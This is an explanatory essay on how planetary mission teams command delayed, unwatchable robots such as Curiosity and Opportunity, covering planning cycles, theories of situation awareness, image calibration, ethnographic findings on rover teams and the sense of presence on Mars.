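# How remote teams stay aware of distant robots and recover when hardware fails

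## Commanding a robot that cannot be watched live

Space agencies explore other planets mostly with robots, which teams of engineers and scientists on Earth command by radio. The team cannot watch the robot live, so it sends a batch of instructions, waits, and learns what happened from pictures and measurements. Nobody can visit the robot to repair it, so a broken part usually stays broken and the team has to find a way to work without it.

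The team needs a good idea of the robot's condition, its surroundings and what will happen when it runs the next instructions. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this knowledge situation awareness. They disagree about who or what has it, and the disagreement matters more here than in most workplaces because much of the knowledge about a Mars rover is on Mars rather than with the team.

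Five machines supply most of the evidence. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), NASA's centre for planetary missions in California, has operated all of them.

| Robot | What it is | Planned working life | Actual working life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit | Solar-powered Mars rover, landed January 2004 | 3 months | 6 years, to March 2010 |
| Opportunity | Spirit's twin, landed January 2004 | 3 months | 14 years, to June 2018 |
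| Curiosity | Car-sized, nuclear-powered Mars rover, landed August 2012 | One Martian year (23 months) | Over 13 years; still working in March 2026 |
| Perseverance | Rover of similar build that collects rock samples, landed February 2021 | One Martian year | Still driving in late 2025 |
| Cassini | Orbiter at Saturn, arrived mid-2004 | 4 years at Saturn | 13 years, to September 2017 |

Popular Science's *Riding Along With the Mars Rover Drivers* (2012), which is based on interviews with the twin rovers' operators, gives the three-month figure for those rovers. The latest pictures in JPL's *Six Years of Curiosity's Wheels on the Move* (2026) date from 8 March 2026, Curiosity's 4,830th sol (a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day). All five machines outlasted their plans, so they can teach us a lot about worn and broken hardware. But the sample is biased toward successes,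 because a probe that fails on arrival leaves no years of operation to study.

### Why nobody steers from Earth

A radio signal travels at the speed of light, so the one-way delay is the distance divided by that speed:

t = d / c, where c is about 300,000 km per second

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, which is between about 55 and 400 million km from Earth, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. A signal to Saturn takes about 90 minutes when the planet is near its farthest, at 1.6 billion km.

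Suppose a rover is driving at 4 cm per second, with a one-way delay of 20 minutes, and takes a picture that shows a hazard ahead. The picture needs 20 minutes to reach Earth. An operator who reacts instantly sends a stop command, which needs another 20 minutes. The rover has meanwhile driven for 2,400 seconds:

0.04 m/s × 2,400 s = 96 m

If the operator thought for ten minutes before sending the command, the rover would travel another 24 m. In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016) studied three periods of Curiosity's work. During one, a push over difficult ground called Artist's Drive, the rover covered 567 m in 12 drives, an average of about 47 m. In the example, the rover would travel about as far as two of those drives before the stop command arrived.

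The operator could instead move the rover a little, wait for a picture, and move it again. Each step would take 40 minutes, so a six-hour working day on Mars would allow nine. Even nine steps would require a continuous radio link, which Curiosity does not have. Its direct antennas carry little data, and the team uses them mainly to send commands. Nearly all pictures and measurements come back through spacecraft orbiting Mars, in three to five communication windows a sol.

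### One sol of commanding

Teams therefore send commands in batches. *Distributed Cognition and the Experience of Presence in the Mars Exploration Rover* (Chiappe and Vervaeke, 2021) describes the routine for Spirit and Opportunity. Engineers sent a command sequence (a list of instructions) once per sol, and the rover stored it and carried it out at set times. Curiosity's team adopted this routine, which Gaines and colleagues describe step by step.

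The cycle begins with the downlink, the data that the rover sends back. The most important orbiter pass, which the team calls the decisional pass, is the last one whose data reach Earth before the planning shift starts. Engineers read the telemetry, the rover's measurements of its own state, to check its health and see how the previous plan went. Scientists look through the new pictures for things worth examining.

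The team starts planning each sol from a skeleton that colleagues who look about a week ahead have already prepared. The skeleton sets out the sol's main objectives, its communication windows and an allowance of time, energy and data. Scientists and engineers draft their own parts of the plan, a planner merges these into the skeleton, and the team meets several times to cut whatever does not fit.

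Then the team turns the approved plan into sequences. A master sequence governs the whole sol. It wakes the rover's computer and shuts it down, starts each block of activity and ends any block that runs too long. The specialists check their own sequences, and an integration engineer combines them. The combined set then goes through more checks, including a simulated run and a comparison with the flight rules, the mission's standing limits on safe operation. After a last review, the team approves the commands for uplink, the transmission to the rover. When Curiosity landed, the whole process took 16 hours over two shifts. By the time of Artist's Drive, the team needed 9.5 hours and one shift.

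The plan for sol 780, a driving day, shows what the rover then does alone. The uplink window closes at 10:00 Mars time and the new master sequence takes over. The rover clears out old data while heaters warm the motors of its camera mast and a cooler chills ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at rocks to analyse them. It examines targets near its parking place, drives, takes pictures on the way, and photographs its new surroundings after stopping. The sol's decisional pass follows, when an orbiter relays the data the team uses to plan sol 781. For the rest of the afternoon and the night, the rover alternates between sleep, further observations and more orbiter passes.

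The rover has to take any picture that the next plan depends on before the decisional pass, and it must not drive away afterwards, or the team would be planning from pictures of a place the rover has left. Planners cannot predict exactly how long a camera will take to focus or the mast to turn, so they give each block some spare time, followed by clean-up commands that halt anything still running and return the instruments to a known state. The master sequence allows the full clean-up period even when everything has finished early. Scott Maxwell, who drove Spirit and Opportunity, told Popular Science that nobody is there "to hit the panic button" during execution, so the team has to think in advance of anything that might go wrong.

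The planning cycle often takes longer than a sol. Because a sol is longer than an Earth day, the rover's afternoon drifts round the clock in California. A new rover team follows it at first, starting work 40 minutes later every day. One mission scientist compared this to coming home from Europe daily. After the team returns to Earth hours, there are periods when the decisional data arrive too late in the working day for a new plan. The team must then cover two or more sols with one plan, and it can schedule little after a drive because it doesn't yet know where the rover will end up. During the first campaign that Gaines and colleagues studied, at an outcrop called Pahrump Hills, seven of the nine planning shifts fell in such a period. On five of the 19 sols, the rover did little for the campaign because the team had no data from after a drive. Very little of that loss came from the signal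 delay, which is only minutes long, and most came from orbiter schedules, working hours and the time needed to build a safe plan.

Commanding a robot that cannot be watched live differs from joystick control, in which the distant machine moves with the operator's hand and the operator sees the result almost at once. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, distinguish two ways to help an automated vehicle from afar. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. In remote assistance, the vehicle drives itself, and a person steps in only when it sends a request. In one of their test scenarios, a vehicle stops in front of a puddle that reflects the surrounding buildings, and the assistant has to judge whether it can go on. The vehicle must be able to bring itself to a state of minimal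 risk, so the assistant's answer is never urgent.

A rover can also stop and wait, so its operators resemble the remote assistant in that respect. But every planning day, even when nothing has gone wrong, they decide what the rover should do rather than waiting for a request, and they have to help before a problem arises.

### Whose awareness?

In 1988 Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of people at work with machines), defined situation awareness by three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues call her model by far the most popular in *State-of-Science*, their review of the field. Schrank and colleagues apply it to the remote assistant, who has to notice a pedestrian, understand that this person is crossing the vehicle's lane, and foresee a collision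 unless the vehicle changes lanes. In this model, awareness is in a person's head, and a researcher can compare it with the facts. Distance makes each level harder because the operator sees the scene through a sensor, a radio link and a screen, any of which can distort it.

The rival view grew out of distributed cognition, the idea that a system of people, tools and machines does some thinking that no one person does alone. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins applied this idea to an airliner coming in to land. The crew must extend the wing flaps at certain speeds, which depend on the aircraft's weight. One pilot reads the weight from a gauge, opens a booklet at the card for that weight and posts the card where both pilots can see it. The pilots then slide small markers round the rim of each airspeed dial to match the card, so they can compare the needle with the markers instead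 of remembering the numbers. Hutchins concluded that the cockpit as a whole does the remembering and that researchers should study it as a whole. Hollan and Hutchins set the limits of a cognitive process by how its elements work together, regardless of where they are, so a rover and its distant team can also form a single cognitive system.

Stanton, Stewart and colleagues applied the idea to awareness in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*. In their example, a gas analyser registers a dangerous level, and a firefighter reads the meter and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees only that the firefighter has paused in a doorway, and orders the crew back to the vehicles. Each has different information, and the response is right although nobody has all of it. The researchers count the analyser as having awareness, at least in the sense that it holds relevant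 information.

This step divides the two camps. Endsley replied in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that her critics had misread her model. The idea that devices can have awareness remains especially contentious. Part of the disagreement is over the word, since a follower of Endsley can agree that a meter holds a reading without calling that "awareness". But the disagreement also matters in practice, because the two sides would look in different places when something goes wrong.

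On sol 963, during Artist's Drive, Curiosity was using autonomous navigation, in which the rover chooses its path from its own images within limits set by operators. The software classed a large rock as a hazard and ended the drive early. Gaines and colleagues also list this drive among those the team had to limit because operators could not see enough of the ground ahead.

An investigator using Endsley's model would ask the people who planned the drive whether they noticed the rock in the pictures they had, whether they realised that the software would treat it as a hazard, and whether they expected the rover to stop short and planned the rest of the sol accordingly. If the first answer is no, the remedy might be a better view of the terrain. If the second is no, it might be more training on the navigation software, and if the third is no, more rehearsal of how a drive can end.

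An investigator of the whole system would trace how information about the rock reached the people who needed it. When the rover stopped, only its onboard computer held the information that the rock was in the way, which was enough to keep the rover from driving into it. The investigator would then ask whether the pictures taken after the drive made the decisional pass, whether the rock was visible in them, and whether the next shift could tell a cautious stop from a broken part. On this view, the system had enough awareness to protect the rover but not to finish the drive, whatever any one planner knew.

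The *State-of-Science* review advises choosing the model to suit the problem. A distant robot usually requires both models, because the information has to get through and someone at the end of the chain has to understand it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what is known about rover teams comes from ethnographers, chiefly William Clancey and Janet Vertesi, who spent long periods observing and interviewing the Spirit and Opportunity team. Fieldwork can reveal habits that no manual contains, and theirs also recorded scientists' sense of presence, the feeling of being on Mars themselves. It is much weaker evidence of whether a habit or feeling improves the results, because no second team on the same mission worked without it. Chiappe and Vervaeke, whose theory of presence rests on these reports, acknowledge this dependence and offer their framework for others to test.

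Engineering records are better at showing what happened and what resources it took. Gaines and colleagues compared plans, operations reports and telemetry over 67 sols and conducted 13 interviews. But the records capture little of the planners' reasoning, because experienced planners drop many options before anyone writes them down. The researchers also often found it hard to tell which larger aim an activity served. They excluded Curiosity's sample-drilling campaigns, so their counts describe driving and observation better than the work of the arm.

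Schrank and colleagues tested how mental load affects performance and awareness. They gave 34 people with technical qualifications three simulated assistance tasks, each with no extra load, with an easy memory task on the side, and with a harder one. Participants resolved the scenarios quickly and reached what the researchers judged to be sufficient awareness, even under load. But they were 23 to 31 years old, most had never used a highly automated vehicle, and they rated their own awareness. The tasks were also routine, and very different from the work of a team in its tenth year of operating a rover whose wheels are wearing out.

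## Reading the robot and its surroundings from delayed data

A rover team works out where its robot is, and what is around it, mostly from still pictures that are hours old. The pictures have unreliable colours and no scale, and some are badly distorted. Dozens of specialists have to agree on what the pictures show before the next uplink. The ethnographers Clancey and Vertesi both watched rover teams do this.

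Clancey (2009), in *Mars Exploration Rover (MER)*, draws on his observation of the science teams in 2004 and on later interviews with six of the scientists. On Opportunity's 25th sol, he sat with 37 of the scientists in Pasadena while they discussed how to approach a rock outcrop. Clancey, who had a background in artificial intelligence and worked for NASA's Ames Research Center, mainly recorded how people talked about the rovers and how sharing one robot changed the way they saw their profession.

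Vertesi, a sociologist, spent over two years with the team, and New Books Network's *Seeing like a Rover* dates her fieldwork to 2006–2008. She studied who corrected the pictures, who drew on them, and how people used them to decide where the robots should go, which is the subject of her article *Seeing like a Rover* (2012). According to The New Inquiry's *Pushing Pixels*, a review of her 2015 book, she also worked as an image calibrator. By the time of her fieldwork, one of Spirit's wheels was stuck and Opportunity's arm had a stiff shoulder joint, so she saw people working with worn robots, which had been new when Clancey first watched the team.

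### Making the pictures trustworthy

The light on Mars changes with the hour and with the dust in the air, so one rock can look quite different in two pictures. To correct for this, each rover carried a calibration target, a small sundial with coloured bands at its corners, whose true colours the team had recorded on Earth. The rover photographed the target every day, and calibrators compared the result with the reference values. In a simplified form, the correction for one colour is a ratio:

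rock's reflectance = band's known reflectance × (rock's brightness / band's brightness)

Suppose a band is known to reflect 40% of the light that falls on it. If the camera records a brightness of 800 for the band and 300 for a rock, the rock reflects 15%. On a hazier afternoon both readings might halve, but the answer would still be 15%. If dust settles on the band and raises its reading by a quarter, however, the rock will come out at 12%, and the formula won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to notice the dust. Mazzotti, in *Seeing Like a Rover*, his review of Vertesi's book, picks out this mixture of machine work and human judgement as one of her better insights.

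The calibrators were also trained to spot anomalies in the pictures, as Chiappe and Vervaeke describe from Vertesi's account, while instrument specialists checked whether the other measurements were reliable. They reported any problem at the start of the next science planning meeting. Repeating the observation then became a priority for the next sol, so replacing a spoiled picture took at least one more sol.

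After calibration, scientists went on changing the pictures for their own purposes. One popular technique, the decorrelation stretch, exaggerates slight colour differences between rocks. Nearly everything on Mars is reddish, so a pixel's readings in different colours tend to rise and fall together. The software finds the combinations of colours that vary independently, amplifies the weak variations to match the strong ones, and converts the result back into a picture, where the differences appear as vivid greens and purples. The procedure is easy to reproduce. When Vertesi asked a researcher known for these pictures to demonstrate his method, he told her, "I just push this button," and a colleague offered to recreate one of the pictures so that she could publish it without asking the researcher. But the technique amplifies noise along with real differences, and someone still has to decide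 whether a purple patch is a different mineral or only a different coating of dust.

The more a picture is processed, the harder it becomes to remember what the camera recorded. One scientist, looking at a picture covered in superimposed data, snapped at a colleague to mark "what's interpreted and what's real". Even public captions can blur this distinction. JPL's *Layers of 'Cape Verde' in 'Victoria Crater'* (2006) describes its image as "true-color" in one sentence and "enhanced false color" in the next. PDS Ring-Moon Systems Node's *Layers of ‘Cape Verde’ in ‘Victoria Crater’ (Enhanced)* is clearer about the same scene, explaining that the picture uses false colour to bring out detail in the shadows. Someone who thought those colours were natural could easily misjudge the rock.

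### Fitting the views together

No single picture shows everything a remote team needs. Spirit and Opportunity each had nine cameras, and their team also used pictures from spacecraft orbiting Mars.

| Source | What it covers | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Orbiter | The whole site from above | Finding routes and places to look from |
| Panoramic cameras (Pancam), on the mast | The landscape around the rover, in colour | Studying the geology and choosing where to go |
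| Navigation cameras, on the mast | A wider view, in black and white | Planning drives |
| Hazard cameras, on the body | The ground close to the rover, through fish-eye lenses | Avoiding obstacles and choosing nearby targets |
| Microscopic imager, on the arm | A few centimetres of rock or soil | Examining grain and texture |

The team went back and forth between orbital and ground pictures. An orbital picture might show a cliff a few hundred metres ahead, but only a picture from the ground could show whether a boulder hid its foot. Steve Squyres, the mission's principal investigator, compared this to a geologist who drives up to a crater in a jeep and takes out an aerial photograph to make sense of the view. Scientists spread large printed panoramas on tables so several people could study them together, or looked at them on screens in two or three dimensions. As the rover moved, some ground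 came into view and other ground disappeared behind rises, so the team had to keep matching new views to old ones.

Switching from an overhead view to a ground view can be hard even for experts. Michael Carr, who had taken part in every Mars mission, told Clancey that he had spent his career looking from above. Working from the ground disoriented him, and he was uneasy about how narrow the science had become. He had to make an extra effort to put the rover's findings into a larger context.

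The fish-eye pictures bend straight edges and make the spacing between rocks misleading. An ordinary lens places an object at a distance from the centre of the picture proportional to tan θ, where θ is the angle between the object and the direction in which the camera points. In a simple fish-eye lens, the distance is proportional to θ, measured in radians. For an object 60 degrees off to the side, the two values are 1.73 and 1.05, so the object appears much closer to the centre in the fish-eye picture. This is how the lens fits in so much ground. Software can flatten the picture, but Vertesi found that scientists often worked with the raw version and developed a feel for the real distances.

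Combining evidence has become harder as the number of instruments has grown. Koeppel (2025), in *Mars rovers serve as scientists’ eyes and ears from millions of miles*, describes how Perseverance's team combined data from several instruments to study Bright Angel, an outcrop at the edge of Jezero Crater with mineral nodules and leopard-like spots.

### Drafts, dots and names

People on the rover team constantly drew on the pictures. When they discussed where Opportunity should go at Victoria Crater, which is about 800 m wide, they marked possible routes and viewpoints on an orbital picture. They labelled these maps "draft" at first so that everyone could comment. Without the label, people could easily have mistaken a cleanly drawn route for a decision. The team also put question marks where they needed more information, and updated the map as the discussion went on until the markings recorded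 what they had agreed.

For work close to the rover, scientists put red dots on a hazard-camera picture to mark the rocks they wanted to measure with Mini-TES, an infrared instrument. Engineers then used these pictures to finish the command sequence. A dot is much harder to misunderstand than a description such as "the flat one on the left", which may no longer be accurate after the rover turns.

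The team also gave its targets informal names, because the international process for formally naming places on Mars is too slow for a pebble that the rover may leave the next day. According to Real Life's *Seeing Red*, the team often named small features after baseball players or friends. Almost any name works as long as the scientist who proposed the target, the engineer who writes the commands and the analyst who opens the data all use it for the same rock. Vertesi noted that the names also left a record of what the team had agreed to examine and what the rover had then done there.

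Each observation also needs a consistent name, because the rover may measure one rock in several ways. In *Requesting Distant Robotic Action*, Wales, Shalin and Bass (2007) describe the naming convention they developed for the mission, which uses abbreviated names and an agreed set of categories for the science work and the rover's actions. They based it on ethnographic study of how the specialists worked with their software, and showed that it helped teams and programs share and identify information. *Communicating Intent for Planning and Scheduling Tasks*, a related paper by Shalin, Wales and Bass, describes a framework for expressing the purpose of a requested observation. This helps when engineers have to shorten a plan. For example, an engineer who has to cut two of six pictures can choose better if the request explains that the scientist is comparing the two ends of the rock.

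### The bands at Victoria Crater

Steep promontories alternate with gentler alcoves along the edge of Victoria Crater. The team hoped to learn from the exposed cliffs how the bedrock had built up, and wanted to send Opportunity inside. The team decided to drive the rover along the rim first, taking Pancam pictures to study the walls and find a way in.

In some of these pictures, the scientists saw bands of different colours in the crater wall. They called this "banding" and avoided the word "layering", as Chiappe and Vervaeke recount from Vertesi's fieldwork. "Banding" describes what is visible without implying, as "layering" does, that wind or water laid the material down, one deposit on top of another. Bands can also form in other ways, such as when water seeps through rock long after it formed and stains or alters some of it.

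The scientists realised that they were too far away to tell. Some arithmetic shows what distance does. Each pixel of a Pancam picture covers an angle of about 0.00027 radians, and the width of ground in a pixel is roughly that angle multiplied by the distance:

- at 50 m: 50 × 0.00027 = 0.0135 m, or a little over 1 cm
- at 800 m: 800 × 0.00027 = 0.216 m, or about 22 cm

A view across the whole crater would therefore blur together any beds thinner than about 22 cm. Broad bands of colour would still be visible, but the fine structure that geologists use to recognise how a deposit formed would be lost. Enlarging the picture or stretching its colours would not restore that structure.

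The team worked out what it needed to see, then searched its existing pictures for the best places from which Pancam could photograph the wall. These became the next requests. A geologist on the rim could have walked along it until the view improved. AAS Nova's *Identifying Rocks* (2022) contrasts people in the field, who can decide as they go, with rover teams, who have so few resources that they must plan each observation carefully. At Victoria, the careful wording helped with the planning. If the notes had said "layering", the next shift might have chosen pictures to identify the kind of sediment in the layers before anyone had established that there were layers.

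Victoria Crater's scalloped rim let Opportunity photograph the side of one promontory from the next. The rover took pictures of the cliff called Cape Verde from its neighbour, Cape St. Mary. JPL's *View of Cape Verde from Cape St. Mary in Late Morning* reports that scientists interpret the upper part of the cliff as a jumble of material thrown out by the impact that made the crater. Opportunity later drove into the crater, and by January 2008 it had spent four months examining rocks in an alcove called Duck Bay, according to *A Panoramic View of the Red Planet's Victoria Crater* (2008).

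JPL's caption of October 2006 uses the less cautious term, describing Cape Verde as a cliff of "layered rocks" based on pictures that Opportunity took from about 50 m away. The layers may have been clear enough at that distance, or the caption's writer may have been less strict than the scientists in the meeting. Either way, the scientists habitually distinguished "banding" from "layering" in their discussions, and someone who joined the team after reading the captions would have had to learn the distinction.

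### Using the body to work out a movement

Besides reading the terrain, the team had to work out what the rover could do there. Vertesi noticed that people often used their own bodies to do this. Her conference paper *Seeing like a rover* (2008) describes them taking on characteristics of the machine, in contrast to the familiar habit of treating a machine like a person. She later named this practice technomorphism.

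Vertesi watched one Pancam operator work out how the rover would have to move its arm to image a target. The operator held her hands up to her head, one for the left camera and one for the right, and turned at the waist. To imitate the arm itself, team members raised the right upper arm to shoulder height and dropped the forearm to a right angle, with the fist pointing at the ground. They then made limited movements, first from side to side at the shoulder and then forward from the elbow. Scientists in planning meetings tried out drives by moving the chairs they were sitting on. The Space Review's *Seeing Like A Rover* quotes Vertesi on people who used their feet, arms and eyes to act out digging a trench with the rover's wheels. Nathalie Cabrol told Clancey that when someone asked for a picture "behind us", people turned their heads without realising it.

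The arm gesture is useful because the person making it uses only movements the rover's arm can make, although a human arm can reach around a rock in many other ways. In the meeting, people want to know whether the rover's arm can come down on the near face of a particular rock from where the rover is parked, and in what order the joints would have to move. They could in principle work this out from a written specification, which lists the length of each part of the arm and how far each joint turns, but they would have to do so again for every rock. By going through the motion, a scientist can discover within seconds that the arm must swing out before it comes down, or that the whole rover would have to turn first.

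Colleagues can also see the attempt and correct it. Vertesi (2019), in *Seeing Like a Rover*, emphasises that large groups decide what such robots do, whereas most research on people and robots looks at one person with one machine. A gesture helps a chemist and an engineer discover that they have different movements in mind before they agree to a plan. Gestures are good for choosing which targets to pursue, but a person's forearm doesn't have the same proportions as the rover's, so somebody must still calculate whether the arm will touch the rock.

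### What people judge and what software computes

Much of this skill is tacit, meaning that people have not written it down and may be unable to explain it fully. Experienced scientists looked at a distorted picture and saw which rocks were near or far, which were within reach, and which they could grind with the rock abrasion tool. They also saw some paths as inviting and others as forbidding. Psychologists call these possibilities affordances, meaning the actions a place allows for a body with given abilities. Affordances change when the body does, so a slope that is safe for a healthy rover may be unusable for one with a stuck wheel.

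Software can now calculate some of the same things. Distance is the simplest, because most of the cameras come in pairs. If two cameras are a distance B apart, and their directions to a rock differ by a small angle θ in radians, the rock's distance Z is approximately:

Z = B / θ

A small error δ in the angle causes an error of about Z² × δ / B in the distance, where Z is the distance to the object and B is the distance between the cameras. The Pancam cameras are about 0.3 m apart, so an error of one pixel, or 0.00027 radians, makes the distance wrong by about 2 cm for a rock 5 m away and by more than 2 m for a rock 50 m away. Software can usually match the two pictures to a fraction of a pixel, which reduces these errors, but they still grow with the square of the distance.

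Once a program has the rock's position, it can use the arm's dimensions and joint limits to calculate whether the arm will reach. It can also measure slopes and classify large rocks as hazards, as Curiosity's navigation software did on sol 963. For anything close to the rover that both cameras can see, these calculations are more reliable than an experienced operator's visual judgment.

People still have to judge what the geometry leaves out. The cameras don't show the ground behind a boulder. Loose sand can be level, so a program that looks only for steps and slopes may class it as safe. Danger can also depend on the season. When the team argued over which way to take Spirit round a rock formation called Home Plate, winter was approaching and the solar panels were producing less power. The scientist James Rice told Clancey that he had pressed for going anticlockwise. The team went clockwise,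 mainly for safety, because the rover might otherwise have driven into shadow and lacked the power to get out.

Experienced teams do not always spot these dangers. Spirit's team had been driving the rover for more than five years when it got stuck in the sand pit where its working life ended. Finding out how often the intuitive judgements were right would require comparing each guess with the measured distance.

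### Learning the skill and being misled by it

Scientists learned mainly by making requests and seeing what came back. Someone who asks for a picture of a rock and finds the rover's own hardware blocking half of it will choose more carefully next time. David Des Marais told Clancey that the scientists first used engineering diagrams to work out what the rover could reach, then used them less over time because they were gaining a sense of the rover's body. A team member similarly told Vertesi that people pick up this sense after working with the team for a while.

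Team members also learned from each other. The arm gesture had a correct form that newcomers could copy, and they had reason to, because team members could recognise one another by it. Nerlich (2012) quotes an account of trips to Death Valley, where the landscape supposedly resembles the one around Curiosity, to give the rover's crew a "gut sense" of the terrain.

A sense of the robot's body can go out of date, however. Suppose a shoulder joint stiffens and loses a third of its sideways movement. A scientist who learned the gesture when the arm was healthy swings their own arm too far, decides a rock is within reach and proposes it as a target. Because the others recognise the gesture, they agree quickly and adopt the same outdated assumption. If the engineers' model of the arm is current, they will find the mistake when they check the plan, but the team will have wasted part of its planning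 day. If the model is also out of date, the team may not find out until the next downlink.

Vertesi's evidence suggests that the team did update its sense of the rovers. She wrote that she could feel a posture or stiffness in her own body for each robot's faults, such as Spirit's wheel and Opportunity's shoulder. But the feeling has to follow the telemetry, since someone on Earth has no other way to learn about a joint on Mars. The review in Real Life retells two of her stories. A scientist found that she could not move her right wrist while gardening, and learned later that day that Spirit's right wheel had jammed. An engineer had shoulder surgery while Opportunity's shoulder was giving trouble. These coincidences show how strongly people identified with the machines, but they are not evidence that anyone can sense a fault.

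Software can change what a robot does even when its hardware stays the same. Squyres wrote that the rovers stopped too easily for small rocks, and that new software should make them stop less often. After such an update, operators who still expect the rover to stop as it did before will predict its drives badly.

People can also credit the rover with abilities it never had. Pancam is at about a person's eye level, so its view makes it easy to imagine that the rover has human legs. Rice told Clancey that he wanted to hop over the rocks and climb the next ridge, and that the slow rovers frustrated him, though he knew they could not hop. The risk is greater when the difference between human and rover abilities is small, as with a step that a walker would hardly notice but a wheel cannot climb.

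### Objections to the fieldwork

The historian Stephen Pyne reviewed *Working on Mars*, Clancey's book about the mission, in *Life among the MERtians* and found it methodical to the point of tedium. He complained that it repeats its themes and labours the obvious, for example by explaining at length that people spoke of the rovers in the first, second and third person. He thought the best passages were the team members' own words. He also objected that the book is not chronological, so readers do not learn what the rovers did and when. This is a weakness for anyone who wants to know how a skill developed, because habits from the first month and the third year can appear side by side.

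Pyne's deeper objection is to the idea of "inhabiting the rover", which he calls a conceit. He thinks Clancey needed people to be on Mars in some sense so that the mission would count as true exploration, and that this distorted the rest of the book. Pyne admits he is not neutral, since he has written about exploration himself and believes Clancey misread him. But his objection is a good reason to treat the interviews with caution. Scientists who describe themselves as merged with a robot, years into the greatest project of their careers, may be choosing words for effect. The turned heads and arm gestures are stronger evidence because an observer can see them whatever the person feels.

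The New Inquiry's reviewer wanted Vertesi to say more about controversy and about who got to join the team. Mazzotti, by contrast, considers her attention to daily routine a strength, because people learn through routine to see the same thing in a picture. Routine is probably the right place to start when studying how teams read a downlink. But a study of how agreement forms will include fewer cases in which the agreed reading was wrong, and those cases would reveal the most about the method's limits.

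American arms-export rules also limited what Vertesi, a Canadian, could observe. She could watch scientists and engineers argue over pictures and act out movements, but she could not watch the engineers who controlled the rovers turn an agreed target into commands at their consoles. Her fieldwork is therefore much better evidence of how the team chose a rock than of how often the engineers' calculations overruled that choice.

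## The sense of being on Mars and whether it improves awareness

Members of the Spirit and Opportunity team often talked as though they were on Mars. They said "we have arrived at Endurance Crater" and spoke of old lakebeds below their feet. James Rice pictured himself there with "two boots on the ground". Nathalie Cabrol warned that if the team lingered, "we" would not reach a safe spot for the winter and would die.

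Psychologists mostly study this sense of presence in people who control a machine directly. Chiappe and Vervaeke explain that when someone moves a distant robotic arm with a joystick, their brain starts to treat the arm as part of the body, and they feel located where the arm is. It is puzzling that the rover scientists felt present on Mars, because they had no joystick or live feedback, and their pictures rarely showed the rover's tools at work.

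Whether the feeling of being on Mars is useful matters to anyone who designs a control room. If it makes operators more aware of what is happening, headsets and other immersive equipment may be worth their cost. If it only makes the work more absorbing, the money might be better spent elsewhere.

### Three levels of presence

Chiappe and Vervaeke base their answer on a model by Giuseppe Riva and John Waterworth, in which presence depends more on carrying out intentions than on realistic pictures. In *Being Present in Action*, Triberti and Riva (2016) explain that people feel present in a real or virtual place when they can do what they intend there. People constantly compare what they intended with what they perceive, and a mismatch weakens the feeling. This is why players can feel present in a video game with crude graphics if the controls are easy, the aims are clear and the story is good.

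People hold intentions at several levels of detail. Triberti and Riva use the example of someone who wants to become a psychologist. This is a distal intention, a general goal that a person can form years before acting on it. It leads to proximal intentions, such as writing an essay now to pass an exam. Writing the essay requires motor intentions, the mostly unconscious control of the fingers on the keys. Each kind of intention depends on different conditions. The keys must be within reach, the computer must offer a way to write and save text, and society must have psychologists and some route to becoming one.

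The model has a level of presence for each kind of intention:

| Level of presence | Kind of intention | Usual timescale | Example with a rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-presence | Motor: controlling a movement as it happens | 10 to 500 milliseconds | Adjusting the arm as the grinding tool meets the rock |
| Core-presence | Proximal: doing a particular thing to a particular object | Half a second to 3 seconds | Grinding this rock |
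| Extended-presence | Distal: pursuing a general goal | More than 3 seconds, and possibly years | Exploring Victoria Crater |

Presence is strongest when all three levels concern the same situation. Someone washing dishes while thinking about a job interview may handle every plate correctly but feel only half present in the kitchen.

### What the scientists did and what the rover did

Chiappe and Vervaeke argue that the scientists had extended-presence and core-presence on Mars, neither of which required feeling the rover's arm move, but lacked proto-presence. They had extended-presence because they set long-term goals they could see were achievable, such as getting Opportunity into Victoria Crater. They had core-presence because they chose a particular rock, decided what to do to it, and later learned from the data whether it had worked.

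Proto-presence does require this, as a rock called Pot of Gold shows. The scientists wanted Spirit to grind the rock's surface, but its awkward shape could have damaged the grinding tool. Engineers who specialised in the tool worked out which angles were safe. The rover planners, who programmed Spirit's movements, then had to find the right direction of approach and write the commands. Spirit carried them out many hours later. The scientists never controlled the arm, and the engineers who programmed it did not feel it touch anything. Spirit could also stop itself if it tilted too far, and it sometimes navigated autonomously.

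Distance rules out proto-presence in any case. Chiappe and Vervaeke adopt an estimate by Lester and Thronson that direct control breaks down when the delay between a command and its visible result exceeds about 200 milliseconds. The signal has to go out and come back in that time, so the greatest possible distance is:

0.2 s × 300,000 km/s ÷ 2 = 30,000 km

Mars is about 1,800 times farther away than that even at its closest. Even delays much shorter than the one to Mars do harm. Burns, Mellinkoff and colleagues (2017), in *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics*, describe an experiment in which people used joysticks and a video link to search for painted stones with a small rover. Raising the delay from 0.3 to 2.6 seconds made the searches much slower, although the paper is inconsistent about how much. The text gives a 150% increase in search time, while a figure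 caption gives 50%.

The problem remains even with a better display. JPL built OnSight for Curiosity's team, which lets people wearing headsets walk through a three-dimensional reconstruction of the ground around the rover. They see their colleagues as avatars, with rays showing where each one is looking. Chiappe and Vervaeke consider this a step towards proto-presence, but the wearer is still standing on an office floor and can't move the rocks. Most people used OnSight alone and for less than 20 minutes at a time. The team kept using ordinary screens for most work, probably because they showed finer detail.

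Chiappe and Vervaeke also call the scientists' presence collective, because no one person formed the intentions behind it. The team settled its goals and daily targets in meetings where anyone could object but all had to accept the result, so a geologist who had argued for a different rock could still share the intention to grind the chosen one. The team's story about itself also limited which goals it took seriously. Members saw themselves as a group that looked for signs of past water, gave every speciality its turn and kept the rover working, so a plan that sacrificed the rover for one speciality's measurement would have had little chance of being accepted.

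In this account of shared agency, the people and the rover carry out a single action together. The scientists form the distal and proximal intentions, the engineers translate these into movements, and the rover performs the movements on Mars. Some readers will object to the claim that a rover has motor intentions, much as Endsley's followers object to the claim that a gas meter has awareness. They could call it motor control instead, and the division of labour would stay the same.

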